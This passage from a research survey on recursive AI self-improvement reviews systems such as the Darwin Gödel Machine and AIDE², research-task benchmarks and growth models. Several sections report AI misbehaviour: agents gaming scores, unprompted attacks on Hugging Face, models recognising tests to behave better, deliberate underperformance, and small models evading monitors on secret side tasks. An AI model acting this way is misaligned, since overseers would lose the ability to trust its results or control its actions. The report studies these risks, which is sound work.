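Two comparisons help to explain the gain. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote all the modifications, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both. Its best agent had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them.

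The improvements also held with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent.

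A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what the team called "significant API costs". It is unclear whether a longer run would have produced better agents. The best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

The model's weights and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. The design also assumes that agents that do better on coding benchmarks are better at improving themselves. This is plausible, since both involve editing code, but self-improvement also requires deciding which features to add, which is a different skill from adding them.

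### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to some problem. A language model makes altered copies of the better ones, an evaluator scores the copies, and the process repeats.

AlphaEvolve's search procedure does not change, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out, but AlphaEvolve can still contribute to recursive self-improvement indirectly. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's applications. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Training a language model consists largely of matrix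 multiplication, so a faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train, and AlphaEvolve could later use that model.

People are part of this loop because they usually write the evaluator, the problem statement and a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. For those problems, faster search would have saved only part of the time.

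### Successors in 2026

Later systems change more of the self-improvement loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improver editable. Many other systems change less, and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that, for software agents, "recursive self-improvement" now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model.

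The experiment closest to AI R&D comes from Weco AI, which develops research agents and was therefore testing its own technology. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does machine-learning engineering and similar work. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The new version attempts a set of research tasks with a fixed spending limit for each. Its grade comes from data it never saw, and it replaces the current best version only if its grade is higher.

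In one eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not part of the run.

However, the human-built agent wrote all the rewrites in this run, so the improved agent did not drive its own improvement. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added an "ignition test" to find out whether an improved agent would be better at writing them. They started six more runs of 50 steps from the same halfway version. The halfway version wrote the rewrites in three runs and the human-built agent wrote them in the other three, with average final grades of 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs,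 and say that a definitive test would cost too much.

Those grades are also very close to the original run's 0.778. The gains may have been levelling off, since a further 50 steps ended with about the same grade whichever agent did the rewriting. The limit could come from the tasks, the fixed model that the agents ran on (Gemini 3 Flash), or the method.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a general rule that an agent's gains from changing itself will level off if all its possible changes come from a fixed range. The gains can keep accelerating only if that range keeps widening. A more convenient file editor saves effort, but it matters more in the long run if it makes new kinds of change possible.

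Testing uses more resources than any other part of AIDE², since running a candidate on all the tasks takes far more than writing it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that reasons about the code instead of running candidates on tasks. This could greatly reduce the resources each round needs. But it also removes the check that replaced Schmidhuber's proof, so whether the system improves depends entirely on how good the model's judgement is.

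### Whether the improver gets better

A better final agent does not show that the process of improvement got better. Even a rising score may be partly luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a loop that tests 99 proposals, none of them a real improvement, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. With independent random errors in the scores, the loop would accept 4.2 proposals on average. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and two and four in two other complete runs, an average of 4.3 across the three.

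This comparison is rough, because errors in a real loop are not independent and AIDE² gave no grade to proposals that crashed. But it suggests that the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that the agent from the main run had really improved. The results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence.

Testing the improver requires a different experiment, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Otherwise, a later improver might look better only because it is working on a system that is easier to improve, or worse because the easy gains have already been made. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, letting the improver change gave better results over a whole run than keeping it fixed, but the two improvers were soon working on different agents, so the comparison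 does not show whether later improvers were better at making improvements.

Few studies have run a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same start with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies that ran an improvement loop, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had run a swap test. Three of the four tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth, of the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results. An AI assistant did much of the classification, and in a sample its labels matched the final human-checked ones only 81% of the time. The figure of four is more reliable, because an independent rater assessed all of those comparisons.

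MetaRSI, one of the three positive cases, tested the original improver and an updated one on separate copies of the same system. The original raised its copy's score by 4.9 points and the updated version by 7.2, so the updated improver was about one and a half times as effective. This is evidence of recursion in the strict sense. For the loop to accelerate, further updates would also have to help, and repeated swap tests would have to show the advantage growing.

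### How the two classes differ

Systems built to improve themselves have several things that a general-purpose model usually lacks when a customer uses it, but the same model can have most of them inside an AI company.

| Feature | Purpose-built self-improver | General-purpose model, ordinary use | General-purpose model, company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to its own code | Can edit its scaffold, but usually not its weights | Usually none | Can work on scaffolds and training code |
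| Score to optimise | A benchmark chosen in advance | The customer's task, which rarely concerns AI | Benchmarks and measurements from training |
| Way to verify changes | Automatic tests of each new version | Depends on the task | Experiments, tests and staff review |
| Compute | Often enough for testing, but not for training a large model | Whatever the customer pays for | Potentially very large, but shared with other work |
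| Mandate | Produce a better version of itself | Finish the task | Help to produce a better model |

A mandate to self-improve is the easiest of these to add. Omohundro and Salib disagree about whether a system would choose to improve itself, but for most purposes someone can settle the matter by instructing it to. Developers also decide how much access a system has, and careful ones may restrict it.

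Wen finds that every kind of self-improvement depends on a reliable signal of what counts as an improvement. A computer can quickly check whether a kernel runs faster and gives the right answers. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is promising or a new model has good judgement, and a self-improvement loop with a poor measure will raise the system's score without necessarily making the system better.

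In the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early example, Zelikman and colleagues put limits on computing in the improver's instructions, but later rounds removed those instructions. In AIDE², by contrast, the share of cases in which an agent gamed its visible score on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32% over the run. The designers had kept the grading data away from the agents, which may have helped, but they did not establish which rewrites caused the fall.

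Compute is the strongest reason to doubt that small purpose-built systems will have a runaway effect. They can find a better way to use a model within days, but training a better model takes far more compute. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because of the compute required.

### Are neural networks the wrong kind of system?

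Discussions of seed AI used to include the claim that self-improvement would be harder for systems whose design wasn't suited to it, and neural networks were a standard example. The reasoning was that a program with clearly separated parts can inspect and fix itself, while a neural network's knowledge is spread across many numbers that nobody can read.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all improved the readable code around a model without changing the model's weights. Other systems help change weights, for example by generating feedback for training. They do this through more training rather than by reading the weights and correcting mistakes, and training costs much more than editing a Python file.

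However, the claim overlooks that a neural network could do the improving. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that there was no feasible version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. These agents run on general-purpose neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the loop was the same for every model and only GPT-4 was good enough to benefit from it, so the difference came from general ability rather than a special design.

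A neural network can help build its successor without reading its own weights, since the training code is ordinary source code that it can edit and test. Neural networks therefore seem poorly suited to the direct self-editing Yudkowsky had in mind, but quite well suited to improving the tools and methods that produce the next network. Nobody has built a successful seed AI of the older kind, so there is no way to compare how quickly the two kinds of system would improve.

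### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that the picture of an agent rewriting itself was misleading. He proposed that AI would develop as a large collection of services that perform tasks for people. AI R&D also consists of tasks, so services could gradually automate it. One service might find faster code for chips, another might prepare training data, and another might test new designs. Each would help improve the others, and developing new services would itself become a service. The technology as a whole would improve recursively even if no service edited its own code.

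Drexler describes the automation of R&D as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He is not arguing that an explosion is unlikely, only that a single self-transforming agent does not have to drive it. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because the world would by then already have services with superintelligent abilities. He also thinks people could guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, so oversight would not have to slow it down.

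AI has not developed entirely as he described, since a single general-purpose model now does many jobs that could have gone to separate services. But his account of the improvement process has held up well. AlphaEvolve fits that account because it improves kernels rather than itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also counts models, people and computers together as the improving system, but cautions that improving one component does not necessarily improve the research ability of the whole. For example, doubling the speed of a kernel does not help a laboratory that is short of good ideas.

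If Drexler is right, counting self-rewriting agents will miss much of what matters. An ordinary coding model could be part of a recursive process simply because many AI researchers use it.

### General-purpose models as the engine

The two classes overlap because purpose-built self-improvement systems run on general-purpose models. The Self-Taught Optimizer used GPT-4 and the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both sold for general use. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test.

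Progress in general-purpose models can strengthen purpose-built systems without any work on self-improvement. The agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher with a newer Claude model than with the one used during its evolution. A better scaffold also makes the model more useful to ordinary customers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) attributes the new plausibility of recursive self-improvement to frontier AI's general abilities, including programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long periods.

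Classifying projects is more informative than classifying models, because "purpose-built" describes what somebody has set up around a model, and another person can build a similar setup with the same model. Interest in building such setups is growing fast. Chen and colleagues searched for research papers that had appeared by 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 106 had appeared since 1 September.

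### Why a small share can matter

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 1,000 independent AI projects. Ten are built to improve themselves, and each has a 5% chance of starting rapid recursive self-improvement. The other 990 are ordinary, and each has a 0.01% chance.

The average project has only about a 0.06% chance, so it would be correct to say that AI projects are very unlikely to start a rapid loop. But the chance that at least one does is

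1 − 0.95¹⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 46%.

The ten purpose-built projects alone would give a 40% chance, and the 990 ordinary ones alone about 9%. A forecaster who looked at a random sample of projects would probably see only ordinary ones and miss most of the risk.

The overall chance is also sensitive to how many projects move from the ordinary class to the purpose-built one. If ten ordinary projects became purpose-built, each with the same 5% chance, the chance of at least one rapid loop would rise to about 67%, although 98% of projects would still be ordinary. Evidence that most systems do not seek to improve themselves therefore helps predict what a typical system will do, but it is not enough to determine the risk for the world.

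The formula assumes that the projects are independent, which is doubtful because they share models and methods, and the unknown difficulty of AI research affects them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that rapid loops are impossible with current methods, and that otherwise each project's chance is double the figure above. Each project's overall chance would stay the same, but the chance of at least one rapid loop would fall from 46% to about 36%.

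If we assume nothing about how the projects are related, the answer could be anywhere from 5% to about 60%. It would be 5% if the projects all succeeded or failed together, and about 60% if no two ever succeeded together.

Companies' decisions about whether to pursue recursive self-improvement also affect one another. Conitzer reports that AI companies are beginning to pursue it, and analyses how one party should choose when another faces the same choice. One company might start because it expects a rival to, or hold back because the rival has agreed to hold back too. An early success could prompt other companies to copy the method, or governments to stop them.

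Projects also differ in how much they matter. A university group that improves a coding scaffold within a fixed budget might succeed and change very little outside its own benchmark. A company that applies similar methods to training its next model has more compute and can use the results immediately. A realistic version of the calculation would give each project its own probability and likely effect, and the few projects with the most compute could account for most of both.

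## What tests of general-purpose models show

If people tell a general-purpose model to do AI research, the outcome depends mostly on its ability. A model might also try to improve itself without being asked, which depends on its inclinations as well. Ability is easier to test because researchers can set a task and grade the result. Inclinations are harder to test because telling a model to improve itself does not show whether it would do so unasked.

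### Research tasks with a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. The model works in a small research loop, repeatedly rewriting, running and timing the code. According to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

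Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative, although a person given a month might get well past a fourfold speedup. A large gain in one step also doesn't carry over to a whole project. If the code took up 30% of a project's time, making it 52 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

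A more ambitious experiment from April 2026 concerned a problem in AI safety: can a weak model reliably supervise a stronger one? Anthropic scored each attempt by how much of a gap it closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 total hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

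Two people together work perhaps 80 hours a week, so the agents had about ten times as long. But the agents' time cost only about $22.50 an hour, and a company can buy many hours at that price. The more serious caveats, which Anthropic itself raised, are that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic describes this as an open-ended project, while *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tasks that an automatic scorer can grade. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents could try any method but could always check it against a numerical score. The paper lists other such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including improving the training of models at roughly GPT-2's level.

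Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the benchmark allows fifteen months later.

A good score can still overstate how useful the work is. A March 2026 study described in METR's *Notes* examined solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-repair benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. All the solutions had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

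### How long a task models can handle

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put many tasks on one scale. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
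2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

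GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

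The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. Recently, the length has doubled roughly every four months.

In 2026 the tasks became too easy to measure the models precisely. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even an expanded set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there is little data to determine the task length at which it would succeed half the time, so a small change in the results can move the estimate a long way. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version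 of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference equal to about eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. They therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

METR responded with longer and messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models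 designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is a fairly ordinary part of AI research, so the complete failure is striking. It also fits the usual explanation for the unevenness, that training on answers a computer can check is hard to extend to work where success is vague or slow to confirm.

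### The same kind of model on a company's own work

METR's tasks are deliberately cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's code. METR thinks of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though an experienced colleague might need much less time. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and are rated substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does.

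OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

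These figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on OpenAI's tasks, assuming that the success rate falls steadily with each doubling of task length. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. The gap is large enough to matter even though the two figures come from different models and different ways of timing tasks.

In OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

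The gap looks wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart to the newest models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that such charts are badly misleading about real research and that the gap is growing.

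Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the times of generally skilled people, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of about three or four. Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do alone in a laboratory. Even so, the agents' success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

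### Research questions with no score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded what the agent wrote. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers or recall them from training.

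One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model, a budget for computing on specialised chips, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

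The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The only obstacle the agents could not get past was a bug in the program that ran them, which the researchers fixed.

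The graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the negative results as findings. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside the model did not rule one out.

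The agents also used their time poorly. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions encouraging them to use it. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

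Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different program to run it. Nearly all the failures recurred, so a poor setup was probably not the only cause. But the sample is tiny. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Both questions were at the level of a top conference, and agents might do better on more routine ones.

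Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, but possible selective reporting and inconsistent reviewing weaken this evidence. A system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

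The agents' own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human graders found later. If models can judge research better than they can produce it, developers could use those judgements as a signal to train future models, much as they now use automatic tests of code. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared to judge them just as well.

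### How much judgement AI research needs

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It found points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of the 129 comparisons in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

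Anthropic chose these moments because the person had chosen badly, so the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise between the two models is more meaningful than either percentage, but it covers only single decisions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made a long series of decisions, and an early mistake about which hypothesis to drop affected everything after it.

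Whether weak judgement would prevent a self-improvement loop depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that researchers make most progress incrementally, by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, a company could make a lot of progress with people choosing the direction and models doing the rest. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score.

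METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the whole company rather than a set of tasks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised one of its conclusions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with the task results, in which current models look like very capable research engineers who need someone else to decide what is worth doing.

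### Trials with software developers

A model that cannot run a project may still make its users much faster. Most estimates of this gain come from the users themselves. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers about early-2026 tools, the median respondent reported that the value of their work changed by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

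People find it hard to estimate how long a job would have taken without the tool. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these.

A randomised trial avoids the problem. The developer lists real tasks, and the researchers randomly choose which ones the developer may use AI for, then compare how long the two groups take. When METR ran such a trial with AI tools from early 2025, the tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. That result is a good reason to distrust impressions of speed, but it is out of date. METR's newer data, reported in February 2026, suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially.

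METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer withholds the five that would benefit, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than in its raw data.

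Developers now also run several agents at once, which makes speedups harder to measure. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, but the developer can supervise four agents at the same time. A trial that measures time per task would find that tasks take 50% longer with agents, even though the developer finishes four tasks in three hours instead of eight.

The latest update thus removes the best evidence that AI tools do not help, but offers no reliable estimate in its place. METR is exploring other methods, including an analysis of 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set an upper limit on the time saved.

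These measurements bear directly on weak recursion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's report that, according to Anthropic, AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own. But a developer who finishes code twice as fast does not necessarily produce better models twice as fast, because experiments and decisions about what to build may not have sped up as much, and computing power may not have grown as much.

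### What models do when nobody asks them to improve

High scores on research tasks are not evidence that a model would try to improve itself unprompted. Claude sped up the training code because Anthropic told it to, and the agents in the supervision experiment worked on a problem that people had chosen. Omohundro and Bostrom, by contrast, predicted that a capable agent with a goal other than self-improvement would seek resources and greater ability to achieve it.

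To document an unprompted attempt at self-improvement, researchers would need to give an agent an unrelated task and an opportunity to change itself or train a successor. They would also need evidence that the agent took the opportunity because greater ability would help with the task. Ordinary repairs make this harder to judge, because an agent that fixes a broken tool to finish a job has improved its own setup, though not in a way that suggests an intelligence explosion. None of the results above is a clear case of an unprompted attempt, but this is weak evidence that agents don't make them, because the tests' designers mostly wanted to measure how well agents do assigned work.

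Kirgis and colleagues' experiment still has some bearing on the prediction. Their agents had a difficult goal, several days, money and access to the internet, and they knew from their own reviews that they were failing. Yet they left more than half of their model credit unspent, whereas an agent that reasoned like Omohundro's chess robot would at least have used the resources it already had. The researchers also checked the logs and code for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They found no significant case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, although some of the collaborators thought that settling so early for a negative result was rather like reward hacking.

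This is weak evidence against a general drive to acquire resources. The agents may have left money unspent because they were bad at planning rather than because they lacked such a drive, and a more competent model with the same goal might behave differently.

A much more worrying case occurred in July 2026. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in August. The incident is evidence that current agents can go well beyond an assigned task, even when researchers have not written a scenario to tempt them.

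An attack that nobody asked for is not necessarily an attempt at self-improvement, and researchers can only infer an agent's motive from what it writes and does. Finding out how a test awards points takes much less work than training a better model, so an agent trying to raise its score would probably try that first. This fits the earlier argument that self-improvement competes with easier routes to the same goal. It is not very reassuring, because an agent that will cross a boundary for one purpose might also cross one to get computing power if a task seemed to require it.

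Inferences of that kind depend on models not disguising their reasoning. In April 2026, METR published a study of how well four models could control the form of their written reasoning when told to. They succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, which suggests that models would have difficulty disguising their reasoning on purpose. A small amount of extra training on a different set of instructions raised the average to 8.8%. That is still low, but inferences from written reasoning may become less reliable as models change.

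METR has also given agents an ordinary task and a side task to do secretly, and tested whether a second model monitoring their actions could detect the side task. A self-improvement attempt in the middle of a customer's job would be a side task like this. Harder side tasks were easier to detect, but small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Because the researchers assign the side task, these experiments don't measure how often an agent would start one on its own.

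### When a model notices the test

Experiments on a model's inclination to misbehave usually put it in an invented situation where it has the chance to do so. They can overestimate that inclination, because a scenario with only one obvious way to reach the goal may push a model into behaviour that would be rare in ordinary work. They can also underestimate it, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

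METR says that AI systems typically recognize tests and behave better in them. A METR study from November 2026 examined how they might recognize a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the environment looked fake, or the task looked like a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that researchers plant to see whether a model will take it.

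Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a model would seek unauthorised computing power in 10% of suitable real situations. If it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, researchers will see the behaviour in only 2% of their tests. If a later model recognises 95%, the figure will fall to 0.5%, and the new model will look four times as safe although it behaves the same as the old one in real use.

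Tests of ability are less vulnerable because a model cannot fake a working program, though it can deliberately underperform. METR notes that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, and it has improved its automated monitors for catching this. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation and gave them the grading criteria, reasoning that concealment is becoming infeasible with capable models and that openness gave the agents the best chance to do well. That approach works for a test of ability but would invalidate a test of what a model does when it thinks nobody is watching.

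In early 2026, METR was still exploring how to test inclination. It was considering highly realistic simulations, though it did not know whether they would be feasible. It was also considering ways to detect from a model's internal activity or written reasoning when the model suspects a test. METR also suggested that companies could track and investigate worrying incidents in real use. These incidents do not have to be staged, but a company can only investigate the ones it notices, and an agent working on its own successor inside a company's research code could easily appear to be doing its job.

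## When self-improvement would speed up and when it would fade: the growth models

Current models still need people to decide which research is worth doing. Growth models describe what would happen if AI systems could do all the research that improves AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect an immediate jump in the pace of progress, because developers would soon be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The pace after the jump is harder to predict. Better software would do more research, which speeds progress up, but researchers would already have made the easiest improvements, which slows it down.

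### The basic equation

The simplest model has three quantities. S is the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. I is cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of I. If S and I both start at 1, then

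S = Iʳ.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The rest follows in three steps:

1. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research arrives twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

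The threshold is r = 1. At that point the next doubling takes exactly twice as much research, and there are exactly twice as many researchers to do it. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

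Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the model must fail before then. With r = 0.5, the software keeps improving, but S rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Results near the threshold are very sensitive to r. Ten doublings would take a little over six years if r were 1.2 and almost 25 years if r were 0.8. A researcher who measured r as 1, give or take 0.2, could not tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

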